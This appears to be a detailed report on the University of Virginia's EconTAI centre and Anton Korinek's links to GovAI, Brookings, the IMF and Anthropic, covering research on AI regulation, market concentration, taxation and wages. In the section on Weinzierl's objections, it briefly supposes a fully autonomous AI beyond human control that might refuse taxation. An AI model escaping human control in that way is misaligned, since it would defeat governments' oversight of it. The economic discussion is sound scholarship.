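# EconTAI's links to GovAI, the Brookings Institution, the IMF and frontier AI labs

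## EconTAI, Anton Korinek's posts, and his earlier work at GovAI

The Economics of Transformative AI Initiative (EconTAI) is a research centre at the University of Virginia (UVA). Its economists study how very capable artificial intelligence would affect growth, jobs and the distribution of income, and which policies could prepare a country for it. Anton Korinek, a professor in UVA's economics department and its Darden School of Business, launched the centre in August 2025. He studied financial crises early in his career and turned to AI around 2015.

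Korinek has also held posts at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that began in Oxford; the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank; and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). He now works at Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier AI labs. Most of EconTAI's links to these organisations come through him, and many of those links are older than EconTAI.

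UVA's College and Graduate School of Arts & Sciences supported EconTAI's launch. The university's article *UVA Economics Professor Named to TIME's List of Most Influential People* lists two other economists in the initiative, Basil Halperin and Lee Lockwood. Besides research, EconTAI runs scenario-planning workshops across UVA. In *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, Cole (2026) writes that the workshops push faculty and students in every field to work out what AI would do to their own subject.

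Little is known about EconTAI's funding. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, recommended a grant of $109,564 to support Korinek's research on the economics of transformative AI (*University of Virginia*, 2025). It published the grant six months before EconTAI's launch, and the grant summary does not name the centre. EconTAI appears to be small. The University of Virginia's job advertisement, *Manager or Associate Director for Economics of Transformative AI Initiative (EconTAI)*, offered a single post, half-time or full-time depending on the candidate, with continuation dependent on funding.

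Korinek and Lockwood define transformative AI as AI able to do essentially all economically valuable work. Korinek sometimes uses the term more loosely. In *Anton Korinek*, an interview with Sablik (2025), he applied it to any AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across all cognitive tasks. This definition excludes physical work, so an economy with AGI could still need plumbers until robots could do their jobs. The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive; the rest goes to owners of capital. Korinek told Sablik that roughly two-thirds of all income now comes from labour, and that taxes on labour probably provide more than two-thirds of tax revenue. Machines that could replace most workers would therefore threaten both household incomes and public budgets.

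### Korinek's posts

Online biographies of Korinek are often out of date. UVA Darden's *Anton Korinek* still describes him as a visiting fellow at Brookings, and VoxDev's *Anton Korinek* still lists his old GovAI title. The dates below come from Korinek's (2025) curriculum vitae, updated on 29 June 2025, with later changes added.

| Body | Post | Dates | Kind of tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| UVA | Associate professor, then professor | 2018–2021; 2021– (on leave in 2026) | Employment |
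| EconTAI | Faculty Director; Faculty Co-Director by September 2026 | 2025– | Part of his UVA role |
| GovAI | Economics of AI Lead | 2021–2024 | Research role beside his professorship |
| Brookings | Rubenstein Fellow; Nonresident Fellow; Visiting Fellow | 2021–2023; 2023/24; 2024/25 | Fellowship |
| IMF | Visiting and resident scholar | 2011; 2013–2014 | Fellowship |
| IMF | Consultant to two departments | 2019/20; 2024; 2024/25 | Consultancy |
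| IMF | Lecturer | 2021; 2023; 2025 | Teaching |
| Anthropic | Member, Economic Advisory Council | From 2025 | Outside advice |
| Anthropic | Head of Transformative AI Economic Studies | From March 2026 | Employment |

*UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) mentions Korinek's leave from UVA and his Anthropic title.

Sources differ on who runs EconTAI. UVA Darden and Korinek's own CV list him as Faculty Director, but the newest account, Cole's from 14 September 2026, lists him as Faculty Co-Director. TIAA, a retirement-finance company that once gave Lockwood a research award, lists Lockwood as a co-director. Most likely, the two began sharing the job around the time Korinek went on leave.

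The kind of tie matters a good deal. An employer pays for a person's time and can direct the work, while a client pays a consultant for one defined piece of work. A fellowship usually brings money or a title and lets the fellow choose the subject. An outside adviser, often unpaid, can offer views but has no vote. Co-authors work together on a paper, whatever the relationship between their employers. An IMF economist can cite Korinek without ever having spoken to him.

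The posts in the table are all personal, and none commits EconTAI to anything. There is no public record of an agreement between EconTAI and GovAI, Brookings, the IMF or a frontier lab. UVA's job advertisement listed liaison with policy makers, "industry partners" and other research institutions among the duties of the full-time post, but it named no partner.

### GovAI before EconTAI

Korinek worked with GovAI before he had a title there. In May 2020 GovAI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, began a webinar series on the governance and economics of AI. GovAI's director, Allan Dafoe, told the first audience that it was running the series in partnership with Korinek, whose work he had come to know through a paper with the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz on AI, income distribution and unemployment.

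That first session, still available as GovAI's *Daron Acemoğlu, Diane Coyle, and Joseph Stiglitz on COVID-19*, already covered much of what EconTAI now studies. Acemoğlu, an economist at MIT, showed that the US labour share had fallen by almost ten percentage points in about 15 years, after adjusting for the changing mix of industries. He attributed most of the fall to automation. He argued that for four decades after the Second World War, new tasks for workers had roughly balanced the tasks that machines took over, but that in the next three decades machines displaced workers 30 to 40 percent faster and new tasks arrived 30 to 40 percent more slowly. He thought the tax code made this worse, because the United States taxed labour steadily but barely taxed software and equipment.

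The subject of tax came up again in early 2022, when Korinek, by then GovAI's economics lead and a fellow at Brookings, opened GovAI's seminar *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). The speakers were Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Gale, a tax economist. Altman had proposed taxing large companies and private land and paying the proceeds to citizens. Other sessions, which GovAI collects in its *AI Governance Seminars*, covered long-run growth, inequality and the future of work. They brought academic economists into an organisation that had mostly studied politics and security.

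Later in 2022 Korinek organised a joint Brookings and GovAI conference on the governance of transformative AI, held at Brookings. Many of the guests came from institutions that feature in his later career. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was a keynote speaker, and the participants included staff from OpenAI, DeepMind, the White House and the National Security Council. Andrew Berg of the IMF spoke on developing countries and Korinek on income distribution. The conference shows that these people knew one another, but not that anyone changed a policy or a product as a result.

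*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 white paper, was the GovAI work that came closest to a regulatory blueprint. It was written by Markus Anderljung of GovAI, Korinek and many co-authors, including staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They argued that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, sometimes after release, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and copies may spread quickly. They therefore wanted expert bodies to write safety standards, and developers to register with government and report to it. They also wanted some means of enforcement, and discussed giving a regulator the power to impose penalties or require a licence for frontier models. Under the standards they sketched, a developer would assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, base the release decision on the results, and keep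 monitoring the model afterwards.

In September 2023, Korinek interviewed Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a Brookings webinar on the proposal's theme. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in an article for the legal site Lawfare also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, again urged strong oversight, transparent reporting and risk management for the most advanced systems.

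Licensing makes it harder for new companies to enter the market, a problem Korinek was studying at the same time.

### Why the AI market might concentrate

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) examines how many companies the market for leading AI models can support. Foundation models are large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that developers can adapt to many uses. Brookings published the paper. Jai Vipra held a GovAI fellowship, and Korinek listed his affiliations as Brookings, UVA and GovAI. In the paper's opening pages, Brookings disclosed that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon are among its donors and stated that donations had not influenced the findings.

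The argument starts from the large sums a company must spend on computing power, data and skilled staff before its model serves any customers. Serving each additional customer costs very little. If training costs F and answering one query costs c, a company that answers q queries pays an average of F/q + c per query.

Suppose training a model costs $100 million and each answer costs another cent. A company that answers a billion queries spends an average of 11 cents on each, while a rival that answers ten billion spends two cents. The larger company can charge five cents and still make a profit, driving the smaller one out of business. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve all of it more cheaply than several could.

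Vipra and Korinek found other forces that push the same way. One company can build several models for different uses more cheaply than separate companies can. Early entrants gain an advantage, though they must keep investing to hold it. Data, computing power and talent are scarce, and intellectual property law protects established companies. The potential reward is also large, because foundation models might be useful in almost any job. A company that dominates them could extend its power into the industries that use them and, at the extreme, compete "for the entire economy".

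Vipra and Korinek recommended that competition authorities keep the market open to challengers by watching for predatory pricing, strategic lobbying and model makers that take over their suppliers or customers. Where one or a few firms dominate anyway, they wanted regulators to treat those firms rather like public utilities, with reasonable prices, quality and safety standards, and equal access for customers. They also saw some benefit in concentration, because companies in a race may release models too soon and neglect safety research, whereas a dominant firm bears more of the cost of its own accidents. But if the whole economy relies on one model, that model's flaws affect every part of the economy at once.

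The argument applies only to the most capable models; Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition behind the frontier. Even at the frontier, falling average cost shows that one producer would be cheapest, not that only one will survive. If the market is very large and customers see real differences between models, several companies can each earn back their training costs. Models also age quickly, so the leader has to pay F repeatedly. In a leaked memo of May 2023, a Google engineer had claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had any real barrier to entry protecting it. Vipra and Korinek rejected that claim, but the market did stay crowded for a while. By October 2024, Korinek was describing fierce competition and an industry at a crossroads in INET's *Neural Network Effects*, where he counted no fewer than 14 companies. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra 2024), the revised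 version of the paper, appeared in *Economic Policy* in January 2025.

### The Senate statement

On 1 November 2023 Korinek spoke at the US Senate's AI Insight Forum on the workforce, one of a series of closed discussions that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer hosted with three colleagues. Senior people from Microsoft, Mastercard, Indeed and Accenture also took part (Hendrick, 2023, *Addressing the US Senate, UVA Darden Professor Urges Scenario Planning*). Korinek signed his written statement as a UVA professor and as GovAI's Economics of AI Lead, and GovAI listed it among its publications.

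Korinek (2023) told the senators in *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future* that AI was beginning to automate the cognitive work that people had gone to university to do. He estimated that the effective computing power behind the leading systems had grown about tenfold a year for a decade. He reasoned that if AI could one day do all cognitive work more cheaply than people, the wages of cognitive workers would tend to fall towards the cost of running the AI.

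Korinek argued that a machine with all human abilities would be just as good at any new jobs, because every new job recombines abilities that humans already have. He was responding to the usual argument that economies have always created new jobs when machines took the old ones.

He did not claim to know that this would happen. He set out three scenarios: AI develops like earlier technologies such as electricity, AGI arrives in 20 years, or AGI arrives within five, that is, by November 2028. He gave each a probability of at least 10 percent, a cautious claim that leaves up to 70 percent unassigned but is enough to support his argument that government should have a plan for each case. His best-known suggestion was a "seed" universal basic income, a nominal payment to everyone that does little now but sets up the payment system and grows automatically if work disappears. He also asked for a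 commission on AI scenarios and the safety net, and for the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services to draw up an operational plan within 12 months.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose representative also spoke, published its objections in *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With in the US Senate* (2023). Number nine is the idea of AGI within five years, though the list doesn't name Korinek. ITIF argued that productivity lowers prices, which raises consumption and so creates jobs. That is a fair summary of the past, but it doesn't answer Korinek's point, because extra consumption creates work for people only if they can still do something better or more cheaply than machines, or if customers want a human to do it. The underlying disagreement is over whether machines will become capable enough to leave no such work.

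Schumer's first takeaway in *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (2023) was the need for guardrails to prevent job displacement and protect workers' rights. Korinek had instead asked for preparations in case displacement happens anyway.

### What joins GovAI and EconTAI now

Korinek's GovAI post ended in 2024 and EconTAI opened in 2025. A research programme connects the two. In March 2024, economists met at a workshop in Asilomar, California, to discuss transformative AI. The workshop led to the *ETAI White Paper* (2024), which Stanford's Digital Economy Lab funded. Korinek listed both UVA and GovAI as his affiliations on that draft. Halperin, who later became one of EconTAI's economists, assisted with the research.

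The next version, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), came out a month after EconTAI's launch and set economists nine "Grand Challenges". Growth, innovation and income distribution are staples of the discipline. The other six are who holds decision-making power, how AI shifts economic strength between countries, how information spreads, how dangerous AI is, whether people live well with it, and how an economy makes the transition to transformative AI. That month the three authors also held a conference through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main network of American academic economists, and asked contributors to suspend disbelief and take technologists' forecasts as their starting point. The resulting book is *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026).

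Sam Manning, a researcher at GovAI, co-wrote one chapter with Tomás Aguirre. The chapter is the clearest current link between GovAI and EconTAI, but the link is weak: EconTAI's co-director helped to edit the book, which appeared under a third institution's name.

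## The Brookings Institution and the research on taxing AI

Korinek held three Brookings fellowships from 2021 to 2025, which gave him a publisher with readers in Washington. By August 2026 Brookings listed him as a former nonresident senior fellow.

Two of his earlier Brookings reports matter most for what followed. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), he and Megan Juelfs asked how a society should distribute income once machines do most jobs. In the other, he and Vipra explained why a few AI companies might come to earn monopoly profits.

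### The public finance primer

Korinek returned to both subjects in a paper on tax with Lockwood, his colleague at EconTAI. They wrote it for Brookings's Center on Regulation and Markets and presented it at the centre's authors' conference. The reviewers were Bill Gale, the tax economist from Korinek's GovAI seminar, and Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School. Korinek and Lockwood also presented the work at an NBER workshop in September 2025. Their slides, titled *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, listed EconTAI as an affiliation and already contained the main argument (Korinek and Lockwood 2025).

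Brookings published Korinek and Lockwood's working paper, *Public finance in the age of AI* (2026), on 8 January 2026. Their plain-language article, *The future of tax policy* (2026), came out the same day. The paper is also chapter 15 of the NBER book that Korinek co-edited. Korinek and Lockwood called early reform "preferable to reactive crisis response" in the Brookings version, but in the chapter they wrote only that they examined it as an alternative. The NBER keeps policy recommendations out of its publications, which probably explains the change.

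### Stage 1: wages shrink

About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour. Payroll taxes bring in about 36 percent of the total and individual income taxes about 49 percent, and roughly four-fifths of the income tax falls on wages and retirement income.

Suppose labour income is 60 percent of output and the government taxes it at 30 percent. The tax raises 18 percent of output. If the labour share falls to 10 percent, the same tax raises 3 percent of output, and even a 100 percent tax on labour income would raise only 10 percent.

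The practical ceiling is lower still, because people work less as the tax rises. Korinek and Lockwood show that, with the capital stock held constant, a labour tax can raise at most s/(1 + εs) of output, where s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46 percent of output when the labour share is 60 percent, and about 9.5 percent when it is 10 percent.

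This is a fall relative to output, not necessarily in the amount of money raised. If AI made the economy six times as large, 3 percent of the new output would equal 18 percent of the old. Korinek and Lockwood accept this, but they expect governments to look for other revenue anyway because inequality would have grown.

For stage 1, they mainly propose taxing consumption. People spend from wages, dividends and savings, so a consumption tax still reaches the owners of capital after wages have dwindled. A steady 25 percent sales tax has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-off 20 percent levy on existing wealth, since the government gets 25 of every 125 dollars that shoppers pay. Unlike a tax on the returns to saving, it doesn't discourage people from saving and investing, because it treats spending now and spending later alike.

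Taxes in the United States come to about a quarter of GDP, and Korinek and Lockwood calculate that raising all of that revenue from consumption would take a tax rate of about 37.5 percent. The highest standard rate of value-added tax (VAT) in the European Union is lower, at 27 percent in Hungary. At high rates, more people evade the tax or do for themselves what they would otherwise buy. Korinek and Lockwood therefore see more reason to vary the rate between goods, for example by taxing easily monitored digital services more heavily than goods that people can sell on a black market. If the consumption tax reaches its practical limit, they would allow some tax on ordinary returns to capital.

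Consumption taxes also take a larger share of income from poorer people, who spend most of what they earn. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing each person's income minus net savings at progressive rates, and using transfers to offset the remaining inequality.

They would also tax economic rent, the return above what is needed to induce an investment. For example, a company might be willing to build a data centre for a 10 percent return but earn 25 percent because it has no competitors. The 10 percent is the normal return, and the government could in principle take the other 15 without losing the data centre. Possible sources of rent include land, radio spectrum, datasets that nobody can copy, and the monopoly profits that Vipra and Korinek had written about. Measuring rent is hard because a large profit may just be the reward for a risky investment on which most companies lost money.

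### Stage 2: AI systems absorb the output

Stage 2 is much more speculative. In it, AI systems produce most output and also use much of it, by building data centres and power plants and reinvesting the surplus. A tax on human consumption would then reach only a small part of the economy.

Korinek and Lockwood model this with a single AI entity that owns all the capital. Each year it uses some resources for its own purposes, the government taxes the remainder, and what is left becomes next year's capital. People live on the tax revenue. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem to harvesting a growing tree.

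Suppose the entity starts with 100 units of capital and has 120 a year later, after its own spending. A 30 percent tax yields 36 units in the first year but leaves 84, and revenue then shrinks by 16 percent a year. A 4 percent tax yields 4.8 units and leaves 115.2, and revenue then grows by 15.2 percent a year. After seven years, the lower tax brings in more revenue each year.

In the model, the best rate depends on how patient people are. If they value well-being next year at β times the same well-being today, the best rate is 1 − β, the human discount rate. Economists commonly put this discount rate at about 4 percent.

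The 4 percent tax falls on the entity's whole stock of resources, not just its profits, and in the example the 4.8 units amount to 24 percent of the year's gain. The rate also depends on a convenient assumption about how readily people shift consumption between years. Under other standard values, in a range that Korinek and Lockwood consider more realistic, the best rate is about 11 percent.

### Which AI taxes, and when

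Korinek and Lockwood used the two stages to sort five popular proposals. Tokens are the small units of text that AI models process, and compute is the hardware and processing power the models run on.

| Tax | What it falls on | Korinek and Lockwood's view |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | AI output such as text and images | Suitable in stage 1, for consumers only |
| Digital services tax | Consumer services such as AI assistants | Suitable in stage 1 |
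| Robot services tax | Services such as robotic home cleaning | Suitable in stage 1, for consumers only |
| Compute tax | Computing hardware and resources | Mainly for stage 2 |
| Robot tax | Owning or operating robots | Mainly for stage 2 |

Korinek and Lockwood accept taxes on what people consume and reject, for now, taxes on what businesses use to produce. Suppose an insurer can process a claim with AI for $1.00 or by an older method for $1.05. A 10 percent tax on AI raises the cost of the AI method to $1.10, so the insurer uses the older one. Each claim then uses five cents more in resources, and the tax collects nothing. A tax on the insurance policy itself would not affect the choice of method. The economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved a general form of this result in 1971. Taxes on inputs also pile up as goods pass from one company to the next. In the article, Korinek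 and Lockwood compared a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

Even a consumer token tax needs a workable definition of a token. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reported this obstacle in May 2026.

The working paper also makes an exception to its case against compute and robot taxes. Korinek and Stiglitz have argued that when redistribution is costly, a government may do better to tax technologies that replace workers, so that companies develop tools that make workers more productive. Korinek and Lockwood accept this argument for robot taxes and extend it to compute and token taxes, though they expect it to lose its force once labour has lost most of its value. The plain-language article omits this exception, and so makes the case against compute and robot taxes look more settled than it is.

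### Weinzierl's objections

Weinzierl reviewed the paper for Brookings and also wrote the NBER's discussion of it. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, suspected that consumption taxes would have to grow, but thought the change would be less dramatic than Korinek and Lockwood feared. Most rich countries already have a VAT, and the US income tax exempts so much saving that for most households it resembles a consumption tax. Korinek and Lockwood accepted this argument in the January paper, writing that current tax systems might be fairly well placed for transformative AI, and thanked him in a footnote.

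Weinzierl was more worried about people who lose their jobs. He doubted that a universal basic income would be enough to help societies through the change, and suggested subsidising work instead, including tasks that are meaningful but pay little today. Korinek and Lockwood's model can't be used to compare the two policies, because its only transfer is an equal payment to everyone. A footnote in their paper addresses the question without mentioning Weinzierl. It cites Korinek and Juelfs's finding that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when they choose whether to work, such as social connection, political stability or a structured day. The disagreement is therefore about how large those benefits are, which neither side measured.

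Discussing stage 2, Weinzierl argued that most countries already tax capital and that doing so helps make the economic system legitimate. He added that some lost investment would hardly matter in a world of abundance. Korinek and Lockwood did not take up the legitimacy argument in the January paper.

Weinzierl also asked why an AI beyond human control would let anyone tax it. Korinek and Lockwood's model assumes that the government can collect the tax. They list other situations the model could describe, such as a few very rich owners who reinvest nearly everything, or an AI that a government or non-profit runs for the public. A tax could work in those cases, but they have no answer to his question if the AI is fully autonomous.

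### Does the advice suit AI companies?

Korinek held an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council when *Public finance in the age of AI* came out. Brookings disclosed this in a note on the article and on the paper's web page. According to the note, Anthropic "did not have any input into this analysis" and had no right to review the recommendations. The working paper's own disclosure page covers Brookings's funders but does not mention Anthropic. Korinek went to work for the company two months after publication.

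Advice against compute taxes suits companies that buy a lot of computing power. But it is also what standard tax theory implies, and Diamond and Mirrlees published their result half a century before Anthropic existed. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, made the same objection to taxing chips and data centres. Cato opposes most new taxes, so its agreement shows only that the argument is familiar. Korinek's interest in the subject also predates Anthropic. Korinek's *Taxation and the Vanishing Labor Market in the Age of AI* covered rents and robot taxes in 2020.

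Korinek and Lockwood also back measures that would cost AI companies money. They support taxing AI services sold to consumers and argue that in stage 2 a government could tax identifiable rents at close to 100 percent without discouraging investment. They mention windfall profits taxes and tougher antitrust enforcement, and they would eventually tax AI capital directly. Some of these measures might not cost the companies much. A consumer-only token tax would cost little for a company that sells mainly to businesses, and a tax on rents can't raise much until governments learn to measure them.

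The article is weaker on existing tax breaks. In standard theory, a government should leave the normal return on investment untaxed, which is different from subsidising it. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge in a footnote that generous deductions for depreciation and interest can push the effective US tax rate on debt-financed investment below zero. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, argues that such tax breaks help fund the AI boom. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, argue that closing the gap between taxes on capital and labour would do more than a narrow AI tax. Ending the subsidies would fit Korinek and Lockwood's theory and cost AI companies money, but it is not among the article's five recommendations.

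Conventional economics is enough to explain the paper's advice, and there is no evidence that Anthropic shaped it.

### Who has used the paper

No government or legislature is known to have used the paper. The closest case is Ramzanali's paper, written for policymakers in October 2026 after comments from several congressional staff. He cites Korinek and Lockwood's article for the three-quarters figure but does not adopt their ranking of taxes. He lists 34 options, including taxes on tokens, robots and computer equipment, and recommends no single approach.

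A token tax now before Congress goes against Korinek and Lockwood's advice. Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in August. Fortune (2026) reported that it would tax major AI companies on their tokens or their revenue, at a rate that rises with unemployment. In a New York Times interview, reprinted as MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), Casar said the tax would apply to whichever measure was higher, so that companies couldn't escape it by redefining a token. When the interviewer raised economists' objection that he was taxing a business input, Casar replied that the tax would grow with unemployment. He had already said that he wanted to remove the incentive to automate jobs, an aim close to the exception that Korinek and Lockwood left out of their article.

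Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax that would take half the shares of leading AI companies and put them in a public fund. Korinek and Lockwood favour public investment funds, but they consider one-time levies on existing capital impractical because owners would see them as expropriation. Sanders got the idea from an article by two other scholars, both law professors, according to a New York Times column quoted on TaxProf Blog.

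The paper has had more effect on public debate. Global Government Forum's *AI’s displacement of workers necessitates ‘ambitious fiscal innovation’, says US think tank* (2026) summarised it for government officials, and Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* used its distinctions to argue against taxing compute. Brookings has continued to work on the subject since Korinek's fellowship ended, publishing *Taxing artificial intelligence*, by Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur, in October 2026.

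## The IMF and research on AI and jobs

The IMF lends to governments in financial trouble and regularly reviews the economies of its member countries. An Executive Board representing those countries sets the IMF's policy. Korinek has never sat on the Board, and his early work at the IMF was about money crossing borders, not AI.

He began in the Research Department, which produces the IMF's forecasts and economic studies. He was a visiting scholar there in 2011 and 2014 and a resident scholar in 2013–2014. He lectured for the Institute for Capacity Development, which trains officials from member countries, in 2021, 2023 and 2025, and consulted for it in 2024. He also consulted for the Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) in 2019/20 and 2024/25. The IEO examines the IMF's work independently of its management and can recommend changes but not make them.

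Korinek's first IEO consultancy led to a 2020 background paper on managing capital flows. When the IMF revised its view of capital controls in 2022, Korinek and two co-authors welcomed the changes but argued that the view still needed a major rethink.

### Reading the Fund

The second IEO consultancy produced the clearest case of the IMF using Korinek's research, though the subject was government budgets. IMF economists write an Article IV report on each member's economy every year or two. In *Reading the Fund*, Amgalan, Cohen-Setton and Korinek (2025) used three language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, to classify 3,115 of these reports by whether they advised the government to tighten its budget, loosen it or leave it alone. They used the majority answer for each report.

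Amgalan, Cohen-Setton and Korinek (2026) later extended the work to 5,618 reports dating back to 1978, using newer models. They coded 105 cases by hand and found that the models matched the human majority more than 90 percent of the time. About 83 percent of the reports advised tightening in the near term, and 93 percent did so over the medium term. But the advice tended to be looser when an economy was weak, and this tendency grew after the 2008 financial crisis.

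Three charts in the IEO's evaluation chapter *Bilateral Surveillance* come from the 2025 paper. The full evaluation, *IMF Advice on Fiscal Policy* (2025), called for clearer advice on budgets, among other things. The Executive Board discussed it in December 2025 and supported its four recommendations. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, fully backed two of them and backed the other two with qualifications in her *Statement by the Managing Director* (2025). In April 2026, IMF staff were still working on a plan to carry out the recommendations. Korinek was one of seven outside consultants, and the IEO also used interviews and country studies, so the recommendations can't be credited to his paper alone.

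### An article about AGI in the IMF's magazine

Korinek's best-known IMF publication on AI is *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek 2023), a four-page article in the December 2023 issue of the IMF magazine *Finance & Development*. It presents the three scenarios that he had given the Senate a month earlier: business as usual, AGI in 20 years and AGI in five. According to a notice on the IMF's web version, the views are the author's and do not necessarily reflect IMF policy.

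The scenarios rest on two views of the human brain. One is that people can always move on to more complex work as machines take over simpler tasks, as they have since the Industrial Revolution. The other is that the brain is a computing device with finite capacity, so machines could eventually match everything it does. Korinek wanted governments to test their tax systems, safety nets and financial rules against each scenario, and to watch AI benchmarks, investment and adoption for signs of which scenario was coming true.

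He presented the same scenarios at the Joint Vienna Institute, a training centre for officials that the IMF helps to run. In his slides, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), he had shortened the fastest scenario, with AGI now three to five years away.

### How automation can raise wages and then sink them

The article's charts come from a model that Korinek built with Donghyun Suh, then a doctoral student at UVA. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding up numbers takes little computing, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot. In the model, machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity at any moment, and only people can do the rest. That level rises as computing improves.

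In a hypothetical economy with 100 equally important tasks, 1,000 machines and 100 workers, suppose machines can do 80 of the tasks. Each of those tasks gets 12.5 machines, while each of the 20 human tasks gets five workers. Labour is scarcer, so a worker earns more than a machine. If machines can do 91 tasks, each automated task gets about 11 machines and each human task about 11 workers. Labour is then no longer scarce, and a worker earns the same as a machine. In general, workers stop earning more than machines once the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour.

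Before that point, automation both raises and lowers wages. It raises them by making the economy more productive, which increases the value of the work that only people can do, and lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Crowding has the weaker effect at first but the stronger one later. Korinek and Suh simulate an economy with ten units of capital per unit of labour, in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Wages climb until machines do slightly more than 80 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent, back to their level before any automation.

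That example holds the amount of capital fixed. In reality, automation makes machines more profitable, so investors build more of them and labour becomes scarcer again. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, if machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, wages grow by about 2 percent a year in the long run. Faster automation means faster wage growth until the automation rate reaches 9 percent a year. Beyond that, investment starts to fall behind, and above 18 percent wages drop and then stagnate. These results assume that some human tasks always remain. If machines can do everything, wages collapse however much people save.

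Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios, each starting with a labour share of 66 percent.

| Scenario | Assumption | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1 percent of remaining human tasks a year | Grows about 2 percent a year | Rise roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do all tasks after 20 years | Growth eventually reaches 18 percent a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
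| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do all tasks after five years | Growth takes off sooner | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some always remain | Capital keeps building up | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The magazine article left out the fourth scenario. The omission matters because a government would need different plans for a temporary and a permanent collapse in wages.

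The numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Korinek and Suh took the five- and 20-year dates from a guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The 18 percent growth rate depends heavily on their assumption that, once machines can do everything, each unit of capital produces half its own value every year. That rate also requires that nothing else runs short. When they added a fixed resource such as minerals, with a 10 percent weight in production, wages peaked after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour stopped being scarce after 25.

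Other extensions predict better outcomes for workers. If AI also speeds up research, wages can rise along with the returns to capital. Society might also reserve some jobs for people, such as judge or priest, and enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing. Slowing automation could protect wages too, but a growing share of output would be lost.

### What IMF staff have found

Korinek had already written about AI as part of an IMF project in 2021, when he, Martin Schindler of the IMF and Joseph Stiglitz contributed a chapter to a book on inclusive growth. They warned that labour-saving technology could widen the gap between rich and poor countries and increase inequality within countries, and called for changes to national policy and global rules.

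IMF staff have mostly studied the jobs that exist today. In January 2024 they estimated that about 40 percent of workers worldwide, and 60 percent in advanced economies, were in occupations highly exposed to AI (IMF slides, 2024). They based these estimates on national labour surveys, not on Korinek's scenarios. Exposure means that AI could do or assist with much of the work. Because AI can help a surgeon make better diagnoses but can also replace a telemarketer, the staff also estimated how far it would complement each occupation.

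Those figures are almost three years old, but Georgieva (2026) still used them in October in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*. allAfrica (2026) reported that she gave a figure of 23 percent for low-income countries and attributed the difference to slower adoption, not better protection.

Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied hiring in a newer staff paper, *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*. They found that vacancies listing AI skills offer higher pay. But as these skills spread, employment tends to be lower in exposed occupations that AI complements poorly, which is a particular problem for young people. They advised countries short of new skills to prioritize education and retraining, and countries with plenty of skilled workers to help companies use those workers' skills.

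Separate IMF research on Asia and the Pacific found that employers' demand for workers had fallen by about 10 percent in highly exposed occupations. *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship* (Liu, 2026) reports that Divya Kirti, an IMF economist, stressed that employers still want people in these jobs but increasingly look for those who can use AI. Georgieva wrote that there was "no apparent impact on the job market" so far. Both findings can be true, since a fall in demand in some occupations may not show up in total employment.

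Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, measured the benefits instead. They valued the time AI currently saves at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of GDP. In developing economies, almost all the value came from a small group of professionals. Their data came from Anthropic's published index of how people use its models, so this link between the IMF and a frontier lab does not depend on Korinek.

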